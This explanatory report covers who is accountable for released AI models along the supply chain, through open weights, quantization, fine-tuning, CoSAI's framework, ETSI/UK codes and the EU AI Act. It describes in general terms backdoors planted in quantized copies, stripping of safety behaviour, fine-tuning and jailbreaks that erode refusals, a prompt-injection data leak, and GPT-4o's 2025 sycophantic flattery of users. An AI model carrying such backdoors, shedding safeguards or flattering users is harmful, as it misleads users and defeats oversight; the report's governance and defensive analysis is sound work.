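# Responsibility for AI models after release: preventing alteration and misuse along the supply chain

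## The chain from developer to user, and how a released model is altered or misused

After a developer releases an AI model, companies and volunteers copy it, compress it, retrain it, run it on their own servers and build products on it. Any of them can damage the model's safeguards or use it to cause harm. Several parties share responsibility for preventing this, under a mixture of law, contract and voluntary industry frameworks. What each party can do depends first on who holds the model's weights.

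### Weights, and the two kinds of release

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it behaves. Anyone who has them can run the model and change it. The developer, meaning the organisation that trains a model and first releases it, may keep the weights and offer a hosted model, which runs on the developer's or a cloud company's servers. Customers use it over a network, often through an application programming interface (API), which lets their programs send it requests. The developer may instead release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. People often call such models "open source", but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that most of these releases leave out the training data and pipeline. In November 2025, the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025)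 estimated that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed models in capability and that the gap was shrinking.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data to change its behaviour. A law firm might fine-tune a general model on its own contracts so that it drafts in the firm's style. Developers use much the same process to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, so later training can also undo the refusals. The refusals are part of the model's weights, and any copy of the weights includes them. Filters are safeguards outside the model that screen what a user asks and what the model answers. A developer can publish filters alongside open weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, observe that anyone with access to the model can trivially disable them.

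Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits so that the model runs on smaller machines. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, explain how this works in GGUF, a popular file format for running models on one's own computer. The software divides the weights into small blocks, picks a scale for each block, and replaces each weight with a short code that, multiplied by the scale, approximates the original number. Four bits allow only 16 different codes, so some precision is lost. But a model with 70 billion weights shrinks from about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight to about 35 gigabytes at 4 bits, plus a little for the scales.

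### From developer to user

In a hypothetical chain, a developer trains a model with 70 billion weights, or parameters, on 15 trillion tokens (words and word fragments) and publishes the weights. A volunteer downloads them and publishes a 4-bit copy. A software firm uses that copy to build a tool that screens job applicants' CVs. A retailer buys the tool and uses it to hire shop staff.

The developer uploads its weights to a model hub, a website that stores and distributes models, such as Hugging Face, GitHub or ModelScope. The hub's operator does not see what people do with a download on their own machines, but it decides which models to list. The volunteer, who uses the same hub, is the quantizer. The quantizer matters because people who run models locally typically run a quantized copy. Liu and Tsai note that this copy usually comes from a third party, without a signature linking it to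 the developer's weights. The 198 popular GGUF repositories they examined in August 2026 came from 61 publishers.

Instead of using the volunteer's copy, the software firm could have rented the model from a cloud host, a company that runs models on its own servers and sells access to them. The host would then handle every request. As the application maker, the firm writes the instructions the model receives, connects the model to applicants' files and chooses which filters to run. The retailer is the deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority in its work, and its recruiters are the users. The applicants do not use the model, but they bear the consequences of its errors.

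Real chains are messier than this one. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which grew out of a workshop with GitHub in April 2024, describes steps that run in parallel, repeat or drop out altogether, and companies that fill several positions at once. A host that runs models for its customers, for instance, can monitor use much as an application maker can. The same analysis follows one harm, sexual images of real people made without their consent, along the chain:

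- The developer can screen its training data.
- Whoever adapts the model can add content filters.
- The hosting service can enforce its rules against models tailored to the purpose.
- The application maker can build in detection and a way for users to report abuse.
- Social media platforms, further down still, can limit the spread of the images.

Whether each of these options is useful depends on the incident. For example, someone who runs an adapted model at home has bypassed the last application maker and possibly the last host.

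Organisations at the end of the chain often know little about its earlier stages. Plexal and GCSCC's *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a study by an innovation company and an Oxford University cyber security centre, reports that 78% of workshop participants said their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain. Only 18 people from 13 organisations answered the survey, so the figure is weak evidence about organisations in general. Limited visibility is still plausible, because a ready-made service hides the layers beneath it. The retailer in the example would know the software firm's name but probably not whose copy of the weights the tool runs on.

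### Four problems that need different remedies

Alteration means any change to a released model's weights, or to the files and settings it runs with. Much of it is harmless, and the volunteer's 4-bit copy is one example of an alteration. An alteration is tampering if it is unauthorised or weakens safeguards. Misuse is harmful or forbidden use of a model, whether or not the model has been altered. Preventing tampering and misuse involves four distinct problems, and a measure that solves one may do nothing for the others.

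**A copy can be changed without the recipient's knowledge.** Suppose the volunteer in the example hides a backdoor in the 4-bit copy, a behaviour that only a particular input sets off, so that any CV containing a certain phrase goes to the top of the list. The software firm sees a file with the expected name, and the model answers ordinary questions normally. Comparing the file with the developer's original does not help, because honest quantization also changes the bytes. A signature from the volunteer would show who published the copy, but Liu and Tsai point out that a dishonest quantizer can sign a backdoored file just as validly as a sound one. A longer chain gives more people the opportunity to tamper with the model. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, across several jurisdictions, and that any party along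 the way may introduce harmful behaviour.

The software firm is in the best position to notice a bad copy, since it chooses the copy and can test it. It can also avoid the problem by downloading the developer's own weights, checking them, and quantizing them itself. The hub can take down a bad copy once somebody reports it. The developer often will not know that the copy exists.

Someone who lawfully holds a model's weights can remove its safeguards. Checking that a file is genuine does not prevent this, because the person making the change intends it. The practice is common. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) covers January 2024 to early March 2026 and counts 3,471 original models on Hugging Face whose makers had deliberately removed safety behaviour. Other people had repackaged these into 8,164 compressed copies, 52% of which came from three accounts. These figures are best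 read as an indication of scale, because they count repositories, which may hold duplicate weights, and a language model did the sorting. 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended such models, and classed a quarter of them as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous.

Anyone can find the public copies of stripped models, because their makers advertise them; keyword searches turned up most of the candidates. If someone strips a model and keeps it private, nobody else will notice. The developer can at best train the model in a way that makes stripping it more work. Hubs have more power over circulation. One of the three large accounts, with 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data. But deleting one repository leaves copies under other accounts, in other formats and on other registries such as Ollama, a popular service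 for running models on one's own computer. Application makers can also decline to build on a stripped model, but that check depends on their good intentions.

**Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards.** The software firm might fine-tune its copy on a few thousand old CVs and summaries, just to get the format right, and end up with a model that refuses harmful requests less often. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several earlier experiments in which training on as few as 100 harmless examples severely weakened a model's safety. Screening the data for toxic content does not detect the risk, because the data contains none.

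Whoever fine-tunes a model is the only party likely to notice that its safeguards have been overridden, and only if they repeat the safety tests afterwards. They can then discard the result or retrain. The developer of an open-weight model can warn people in its documentation and supply the tests, but it cannot see the results. Some developers of hosted models let customers fine-tune through an API, and Tse and colleagues note that this too can override safeguards, but the developer still holds the altered weights and can test them before serving them. Partnership on AI separates this kind of reckless or uninformed use from deliberate misuse. The distinction is useful in practice because better guidance helps careless firms but does little about malicious ones.

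**Misuse of an unaltered model.** A fraudster can use the developer's original weights to write convincing letters from a bank. A recruiter at the retailer can try to use the CV tool to weed out older applicants. No file in the chain has been altered, so a check of the weights would find nothing wrong. Misuse shows up in the pattern of requests, so whoever runs the model is in a position to notice it. That may be the developer of a hosted model, a cloud host, the application maker or, for its own staff, the deployer. The same party can usually stop the misuse by refusing the request or closing the account. When the misuser runs the model on a private machine, nobody else in the chain sees the requests, and it is left to victims, the police or the platforms where the output appears to discover the misuse.

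### What the developer can still do after release

OpenAI provided examples of both kinds of release within a few months of each other, and Casper and colleagues use the pair to show the difference. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the tests before launch had generally looked good, although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.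 ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and none of them had to install anything to get the fix.

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b as open-weight models. The larger has 117 billion parameters, according to *Introducing gpt-oss*. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to get past refusals, and that OpenAI would have no way to add further protections or revoke access. It also says that businesses building on the models may need to add their own safeguards to match those around OpenAI's hosted products. When Casper and colleagues wrote, people were downloading the larger model from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. A fault like the one in GPT-4o would have stayed in each copy until its holder chose to replace it.

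| What the developer wants to do | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a fault | Changes the model on the server, for all customers at once | Publishes a new version, which holders may ignore |
| Watch for misuse | Monitors requests and accounts | Follows public copies and other people's reports |
| Keep filters running | Runs them itself | Supplies them, and the holder can switch them off |
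| Stop a particular user | Closes the account | Has no technical means |
| Withdraw the model | Ends the service | Takes down its own files, while existing copies keep working |

Microsoft has tried the last of these with an open release. On 25 August 2025 it published VibeVoice-TTS, a model that turns text into conversational speech up to 90 minutes long. *VibeVoice* (2025) records that Microsoft removed the code eleven days later, after discovering that people had used the tool in ways inconsistent with its stated purpose. A group calling itself vibevoice-community (2025) dates its backup to the day before Microsoft's notice, and relied on the permissive MIT licence under which Microsoft had published the code. The group has since added unofficial code for fine-tuning, so the surviving version is easier to adapt than the one Microsoft withdrew. In August 2026 the larger model could still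 be downloaded from a Hugging Face page outside Microsoft's account, *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern because, once weights are out, the risks cross borders and nobody can reverse the release.

Hosting a model gives its developer more control than an open release does, but that control is limited. The developer sees requests and answers but often knows little about how customers use them. Users also find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. A developer can withdraw a model only while its weights stay secret. In 2023, Meta's LLaMA model leaked onto public platforms, including GitHub and Hugging Face. Such a leak leaves the developer in much the same position as an open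 release.

An open-weight developer keeps some influence, mostly indirect. Tse and colleagues suggest watching for abuse of comparable hosted models, monitoring altered versions that appear in public, and sharing warnings with others in the field. They accept that none of this restores the developer's view of how people use the model. Getting corrections to users is also difficult. If the developer in the invented example finds a month after release that its model reveals applicants' personal details, it can publish corrected weights the same afternoon. The volunteer then has to make a new 4-bit copy, the software firm has to hear about it, test it and install it, and the retailer has to accept the update. If the firm had rented the model from a cloud host, the host could have made the change for all its customers in one step.

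## Deciding who is accountable for what

Nobody in the example has agreed to pass a corrected model along the chain. The parties could settle most such duties in advance by listing every task and putting one name beside each. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of research on AI governance, recommends dividing accountability before deployment instead of reconstructing it after an incident, when the parties may deflect blame. It also makes sense to draw up the list before signing contracts, because a software firm that finds a task nobody will take on can then still choose another model or supplier.

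Such lists often distinguish the responsible party, who does the work, from the accountable party, who answers for whether it gets done. For instance, the retailer's recruiters might be responsible for checking the CV tool's rankings, while the retailer is accountable for making sure they do it.

### Upstream, downstream or by control

The case for placing duties on the developer is that many organisations depend on the largest models, which few can afford to train. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, point out that if a facial recognition service performs poorly on some groups of people, every application that relies on it inherits the bias. A correction by the developer can therefore help everyone at once, as OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o did. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, warns that small companies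 further down the chain may lack the power, access or skill to deal with every risk, and wants them to have a way of passing problems back to the supplier who can fix them.

Those who would place duties on the deployer argue that a developer knows its model's weaknesses but not what a hospital or a shop will do with it. Brown says the UK relies on the existing regulator in each sector for a similar reason, because that regulator understands the setting. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, gives an example in *Who's responsible when AI goes wrong* (2026). Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable. No model developer could have checked that answer against the airline's policy. According to CoSAI, the problem was that nobody at the airline was clearly responsible for deciding what the chatbot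 could promise.

But knowing the context is not enough. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a study of British and EU regulation, finds that most rules fall on the organisation using the AI, which may then answer for risks it can neither understand nor control. The developer may have kept a weakness confidential, or may not know that it created one. In Brown's example, a hospital buys a tool that looks for cancer in lung X-rays, and the tool's maker has bought a speech recognition model for doctors' comments from another company. The hospital knows its patients, but it needs documentation from both companies to judge the tool.

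A third principle makes whoever controls a component responsible for it. It comes from cloud computing, where customers and providers once disagreed about who had to prevent a breach. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026) describes the arrangement they settled on, in which the provider secures the buildings and hardware, and the customer secures its own data, accounts and applications. A customer that controls more of the system has to secure more of it. BSA (2025), a trade association for software companies, also argues that duties should depend on whether a company develops, integrates or deploys AI, because its role determines what it can do. BSA says that blurring these roles overburdens one party or lets another escape responsibility.

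Control is the best starting point for a first draft because the companies can check it, for example by confirming whether the retailer can edit the system prompt. Starting with control also prevents the common trick of naming the last company in the chain as owner of everything. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that recording a downstream firm as owner of a system does not by itself make it responsible for layers it cannot control. But control does not guarantee knowledge, so Reed and colleagues would weigh what each party contributed to the risk, what it knew, what it controlled and what it could have prevented. Under their proposal, the organisation using the AI would keep the primary responsibility. Microsoft funded the work and, as a large supplier, has an interest in where duties fall, but the proposal would add duties for suppliers.

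### The Coalition for Secure AI's framework

CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) applies the control principle in detail. CoSAI's governing board approved version 1.0 on 26 May 2026, after contributions from Cisco, Meta, Anthropic, IBM and others. It divides an AI system into five layers:

- **Business and usage** covers the organisation's decision to use AI, its compliance with the rules of its sector and the conduct of its staff.
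- **Information** covers data, including who classifies it and what the system may read.
- **Application** covers the product that people use, with its filters, input checks and connections to other software.
- **Platform** covers the computing infrastructure and the services that run the model.
- **Model provider** covers training, testing, documentation and the disclosure of weaknesses.

CoSAI also defines eight roles. Four supply the parts: the model provider, the data provider, the platform provider and the company that supplies tools for building agents (AI systems that take actions themselves). A model-serving operator runs the model, and an application developer builds the product. The last two roles are the system's users and the governance staff who set rules for it and check compliance. The volunteer in the example is hard to place because CoSAI counts anyone who significantly modifies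 a model for distribution as a model provider, but does not settle whether compressing the weights is a significant modification.

The central rule is that each component has exactly one accountable party, though others may do the work or support it. For an application's safety systems, CoSAI makes the application developer accountable and the deploying organisation responsible, with the remaining parties in support.

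CoSAI illustrates the rule with a data leak. A company runs a customer service chatbot with access to a database. An attacker uses prompt injection, which means feeding the model text that it treats as instructions, and the chatbot reveals customers' personal details. The division is as follows:

- The model provider is accountable for how easily the base model falls for prompt injection, and for documenting known weaknesses.
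- The platform provider is accountable for protections in the infrastructure, such as keeping one customer's processes apart from another's, which limit how far the damage spreads.
- The application developer is accountable for the filters, input checks and access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the personal details.
- The deploying organisation is accountable for classifying the data, for deciding what the chatbot could read, and for having a plan for incidents.

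So four parties are accountable for one leak, each for a different control. CoSAI says that otherwise the model provider usually blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames its customer, and the application team blames the model. The example makes the benefit plausible, but CoSAI offers no data on whether companies that use the framework resolve incidents faster.

The split also depends on what the customer buys. With software as a service (SaaS), such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot, it buys a finished application. With platform as a service (PaaS), such as Amazon's Bedrock, it builds its own application on models that the provider runs. With infrastructure as a service (IaaS), it rents computers and runs the model itself. CoSAI gives the customer these tasks:

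| Layer | SaaS | PaaS | IaaS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business and usage | Governance, staff training, use policies | The same, plus compliance | Primary ownership |
| Information | Data governance and classification | Data governance, privacy controls, training data | Everything except isolation and data location |
| Application | Settings and business rules | Design, safety systems, secure integration | Everything above the provider's access controls |
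| Platform | Usage limits, choice of model if offered | Choice of model, decisions on fine-tuning | Operating system, model serving, filters, monitoring |
| Model provider | Nothing | Evaluating models and choosing a supplier | Procurement, licensing, deployment, safety |

A software firm that runs an open-weight model on rented machines falls in the last column. CoSAI makes such a firm fully accountable for the model's behaviour and for the governance of its training data. The firm can test the behaviour, but it had no part in choosing the data and may not be able to find out what it was. A more realistic entry would make the firm accountable for its decision to use a model with those gaps. For fine-tuning, by contrast, CoSAI makes the model provider accountable and the application developer only responsible. That suits a hosted model, but the provider of an open-weight model never sees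 the fine-tuned copy, so the firm that did the fine-tuning should be accountable for it.

The framework sets no penalties and leaves consequences to law and contracts, but it lists the evidence that each party should produce. Security Boulevard's *The AI Shared Responsibility Gap* (2026) argues that naming an owner achieves little without proof from an independent auditor, such as the SOC 2 reports that cloud customers get on a provider's controls. CoSAI asks platform providers for such reports, but it mainly asks model providers for documentation and test results, which they can produce themselves. A buyer who wants independent proof about the model will have to ask for it separately.

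### The European standard and the UK code

Governments and standards bodies have approached the same task from the security side. The UK government published its voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) on 31 January and submitted it to ETSI, a European standards body, to form the basis of a global standard. ETSI published the resulting standard, EN 304 223, as *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025).

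ETSI adopted EN 304 223 on 8 December 2025 and published it that month as version 2.1.1. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting standards. Estonia's edition took effect on 31 December 2025. Like other European standards, EN 304 223 is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. The Estonian listing, EVS's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), does not link it to any EU directive or regulation, so following it does not necessarily prove compliance with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

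Both texts contain 13 principles and assign most duties to three groups. Developers create or adapt a model or system. System operators embed or deploy one in their infrastructure. Data custodians control data permissions and maintain the data's integrity. "Developer" therefore covers more than the organisation that first trains a model. It covers the software firm and, because it includes individuals, appears to cover the volunteer too. The retailer is a system operator, and probably the data custodian for its applicants' files.

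The standard's principles normally state who has the primary duty. Eight name developers and system operators together, and three add data custodians. Only Principle 8, on documentation, names developers alone, and Principle 10, on communication with users, names nobody. Most primary duties are therefore joint, in contrast to CoSAI's rule, and a company cannot learn from the headings alone who has to do what.

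The provisions under each heading are more precise. Developers must release cryptographic hashes of the model components they pass on. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, so a recipient whose copy gives a different one knows the file has changed. Developers must also supply security updates where possible, and system operators must deliver them to users. Developers and system operators who intend to use a released model must rerun evaluations on it. If developers find a threat they cannot resolve, they must tell system operators, who must tell users. Data custodians must ensure that the system's intended use suits the sensitivity of the data behind it. Even Principle 10 is clearer at this level. Lewis Silkin's *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025), a law firm's guide to the UK code, labels each duty with the party that owes it. Under Principle 10, it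 lists system operators as responsible for guiding users and developers as responsible for supplying the necessary information.

The two texts set out nearly the same duties. ETSI adds that system operators who change a system can become providers under the AI Act, which has its own tests for this. The UK code adds guidance on vendors, stating that organisations which offer or sell models without developing or deploying them are "not likely to be in scope". That appears to exclude a model hub, at least when it only distributes files. ETSI's text omits this guidance, but none of its three groups clearly includes a hub either. Dividing responsibility as either document does would therefore leave out a party with real power over bad copies. Both documents also state that some of the developers' duties apply less well to open-source models.

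### Faults that arise between components

Every scheme so far assumes that people can divide an AI system into parts and give each part an owner. Cobbe and colleagues question this. In their view, the companies in a chain rely on each other's work and produce the outcome together. Typically no single company controls the whole. Testing the parts separately does not settle whether the combination is safe, because statistical guarantees can fail when systems are combined, and each tester may have planned for different threats.

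Suppose the CV tool begins to rank older applicants too low. The developer had tested the original weights for age bias and found little. The volunteer's compression kept the model's general accuracy but made it slightly worse at following long instructions. The software firm's system prompt favours recent experience and ends with an instruction not to penalise age, which the compressed model sometimes fails to follow. The retailer's job description stresses up-to-date skills. Each choice looks defensible, and the fault appears only when they are combined. Reed and colleagues describe failures of this type, in which nobody is fully to blame.

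Accountability is hard to assign partly because companies cannot see far along the supply chain. Cobbe and colleagues call this limit the accountability horizon and put it at one or two steps in each direction. *Position is Power* (2025), a study of bias from system prompts, describes how several companies in a chain can each add a system prompt to the same model but see only their own. CoSAI assigns an owner to every type of prompt, which helps when one prompt is faulty but does not reveal how two individually sound prompts interact.

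Component ownership may also encourage people to ignore problems outside their own component. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) notes that companies in modular chains tend to accept responsibility only for the parts they control, and may ignore harms elsewhere. *No One to Blame* (2026) quotes a machine learning engineer as saying, "I am just using someone else's component."

CoSAI does not always follow its own rule. It makes the agent platform and the application developer share accountability for agents that work with little or no supervision. On a platform service, it also marks accountability for the documents a system retrieves to answer a question as shared. Its list of evidence names two accountable parties for three of the five layers. These exceptions are mostly where different companies' work overlaps, which is where Cobbe and colleagues would expect trouble.

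The reply is to treat the assembled system as another component and give it an owner. CoSAI partly does this by making the application developer accountable for secure integration. In the example, the software firm would own the combination because it chose the parts and can test them together. Even if it did not cause the age bias, it would be responsible for looking for such faults, receiving reports of them, and getting the others to help. Cobbe and colleagues do not reject allocation itself. They accept that some companies matter more to an outcome than others, and want each company's accountability to depend on what it does for the rest.

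This reply answers who has to act first, but it does not give the software firm the knowledge or bargaining power it lacks. Cobbe and colleagues observe that customers usually depend on a large provider far more than it depends on any one of them, and often have to accept its standard terms. The firm can test its tool on matched CVs that differ only in age, but it cannot make the developer explain the training data. A workable division of accountability therefore has to record what the other parties owe the accountable one. If a supplier refuses to provide something essential, the firm should replace the component or limit what the tool does. Who pays for any harm is a separate question. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, notes that some already argue for liability without proof of fault because it is hard to single out one culprit.

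### Drawing up the division

CoSAI allows 30 days for the first version. In the first week, an organisation lists its AI systems and suppliers, the rules that apply, and any component without a clear owner. In the second week, it compares the list with its existing controls, contracts and past incidents. It spends the remaining two weeks negotiating with suppliers and deciding how the parties will coordinate. For each component, it can usually reach a first answer about accountability by asking who can change the component, who would notice a failure, and who could repair it. If these are different companies, the one that can change the component is normally accountable, and the one that would notice a failure has a duty to report it.

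The accountable party also has to be someone the harmed party can identify and hold to account. The volunteer in the example may be anonymous and has no contract with anyone, so making the volunteer accountable for the 4-bit copy would be fair in theory but would not help the retailer. The software firm should answer for its choice to rely on that copy.

Each company also needs to assign its responsibilities to specific people inside it. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a European Commission publication on the code for general-purpose AI models, describes four functions that a provider must assign internally: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. A small software firm could name one person to own each responsibility and another to check the work.

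The people affected provide a final test. A rejected applicant knows the retailer's name and probably nobody else's, so the retailer needs to receive complaints even when the fault lies further up. For the invented chain, with the software firm running the volunteer's copy itself, the division might look like this:

| Item | Accountable party | What others owe |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights, their tests and documentation | Developer | The software firm reports faults it finds |
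| Listing and removal of copies | Hub operator | Anyone who finds a bad copy reports it |
| Choice and testing of the 4-bit copy | Software firm | The developer supplies hashes and safety tests for the original |
| Fine-tuning and the safety tests after it | Software firm | The developer documents known risks |
| System prompt, filters and access to files | Software firm | The retailer specifies what the tool may read |
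| The assembled tool, including faults between parts | Software firm | The developer and retailer help to trace faults |
| Use in hiring and the conduct of recruiters | Retailer | The software firm explains the tool's limits and supplies logs |
| Applicants' questions and complaints | Retailer | The software firm investigates and corrects the tool |

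## What EU law requires, and when altering a model makes someone its provider

The companies in the example can negotiate much of what is in that table, but EU law settles part of it. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places most of its duties on the provider. A provider is anyone who develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name, even free of charge. A company that alters somebody else's system or model can also become a provider, sometimes without realizing it.

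The Act has separate rules for models and systems. In the example, the developer's weights are a general-purpose AI model, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. The CV tool is an AI system. The strictest rules for systems apply to those classed as high-risk. Some of these are regulated products, such as medical devices, or safety components in such products. Others serve purposes listed in Annex III, including recruitment, education and law enforcement. Providers of general-purpose models mainly have to produce documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. They have further duties if the model has systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

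In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment postponed the high-risk rules, added two bans and specified the original provider's obligations to a new one. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows each addition and deletion.

### Security duties

Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to withstand outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change the systems' behaviour or performance. The provider must choose protections suited to the circumstances and risks. Where appropriate, these include defences against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, and attempts to extract confidential information. The backdoor the volunteer might hide in the 4-bit copy resembles a poisoned component. Once the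 rule applies, the software firm, as provider of the CV tool, will have to guard against such a backdoor even if someone else planted it.

The provision only concerns unauthorised outsiders, so it would not apply if the software firm weakened the model's refusals through its own fine-tuning. That fault would be relevant to the rest of Article 15, which requires accuracy and robustness, and to the provider's separate duty to manage risks. A firm may be able to reuse security work done under another law. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* reproduces the legislature's explanation that a high-risk system which meets the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting Article 15's security requirements, to the extent that the product's declaration of conformity covers them.

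Article 55(1)(d) requires providers of models with systemic risk to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The European Commission says this is meant to prevent theft, misuse and the widespread consequences of a malfunction. Providers can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice from July 2025, or they can argue to the Commission that another method is adequate.

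The Code's safety and security chapter commits signatories to keeping model weights secret. They must define a security goal that names the attackers they intend to resist, including insiders and hostile non-state groups, and protect the weights until they publish or securely delete them. This commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than some model whose weights anyone can already download. A second commitment requires safeguards robust enough to withstand pressure such as jailbreaks and hostile fine-tuning, and signatories must take account of how they release the model.

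For an open-weight model, therefore, the secrecy commitment ends at release, and only the safeguards and the provider's assessment of risk remain. Those duties apply even if the model has a free licence, because the Act's exemptions for open-source models exclude models with systemic risk. But many widely used open-weight models may be too small to fall under Article 55. The developer's model in the example is too small, as the calculation below shows.

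### The bans on intimate images without consent and child abuse material

Two new bans in Article 5 have applied since 2 December 2026, later than the article's other bans (Abreu Advogados, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, 2026). The first bans AI systems that, without an identifiable person's explicit consent, generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of that person's intimate parts or of that person in sexually explicit activity. The second bans systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material. Both apply to free and open-source systems, which the Act otherwise largely exempts.

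For a provider, the role of preventive measures depends on what the system is for. If its intended purpose is to make the forbidden material, the provider may not put it on the market, and no filter changes that. An app that promises to undress people in photographs is the obvious case. For every other system, the ban applies only if two conditions are met together:

- The system's design or capabilities make the forbidden output a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, without significant technical modification.
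- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent that output reliably and to correct misuse that the provider observes or learns of from reports.

An ordinary image generator can usually produce such pictures unless somebody prevents it, so the first condition will often be easy to meet. Whether the provider breaks the law then depends almost entirely on the safeguards. Releasing the system without adequate safeguards breaks the ban, even if nobody has yet made an image with it. If the safeguards are adequate, the provider does not break the ban even when a determined user occasionally gets past them.

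The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede a law's articles, list possible measures: cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, restricting use, detecting abuse, and acting on complaints. They describe measures as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The article itself is stricter and requires reliable prevention. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but recitals are not binding on their own, so a provider would be unwise to rely on a modest reduction.

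Released weights raise a harder question, because the Act does not define "significant technical modification". Retraining a model on explicit images probably qualifies, but deleting a filter shipped as a separate file probably does not, because it is trivial. A provider that releases an image generator openly and relies on a detachable filter is therefore taking a legal risk. It has a better argument if the safeguards are part of the weights or if the training data excluded the relevant material. Under the recitals, corrective measures after release need only be reasonable for the way the provider distributes the system, and open-source release is given as an example.

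The bans also leave two gaps. They apply to AI systems, so it is doubtful whether they cover someone who uploads a model's weights without software to run them. And a deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to make the forbidden material, but the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activity. Someone who makes the material for personal use is therefore liable under criminal law, if at all. The ban still covers companies that sell access to a stripped model for this purpose, because they are providers whose product has a forbidden purpose.

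### How someone becomes the provider of a high-risk system

Article 25 sets out when a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party takes over a provider's duties for a high-risk system. The European Commission's *Article 25* gives the amended text, which has three triggers:

- The company puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. If the retailer supplied the CV tool to its franchisees under the retailer's brand, it would become the provider, although the parties could agree by contract to divide the duties differently.
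- The company makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- The company changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk. General-purpose systems such as chatbots are included.

The software firm in the example is a provider under the ordinary definition, without any of these triggers, because it built a new system from a model and sells that system under its own name. The triggers would matter if it had started with a finished chatbot. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), describes a company that licenses a general-purpose chat system and uses an API to send it a job description and a batch of CVs, with instructions to return a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though nobody has changed the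 weights, because it has given the chat system a recruitment purpose.

CERRE regards it as unclear whether a company also crosses this line when it gives all its employees a general assistant and HR staff use it in hiring. In CERRE's example, the staff rank applicants by hand but use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it to compare candidates' skills and degrees. A low threshold would turn a great many ordinary customers into providers, who would have to carry out a conformity assessment (the formal check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements). But if the threshold were high, a company could do the same work as the CV tool without becoming a provider, by typing in the instructions each time. Until the Commission gives guidance, the safest course for an employer is to tell staff what they may not ask the assistant to do, including comparing or ranking applicants.

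When one of the triggers applies, the first provider stops being the provider of that specific system but remains responsible for unmodified copies. It must also cooperate closely with the new provider and supply the information, technical access and other help that the new provider reasonably needs to comply. Under the Digital Omnibus, this includes, where relevant, handing over sufficient technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and ways the system fails, and giving targeted access for testing and validation.

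The new wording partly addresses the complaint that a company at the end of the chain may be responsible for risks it cannot understand. If the retailer substantially modifies the CV tool, it can demand the software firm's list of known failures. But Article 25(2) gives the retailer a claim only against the system's first provider, the software firm, which may have no useful information about how the developer trained the model.

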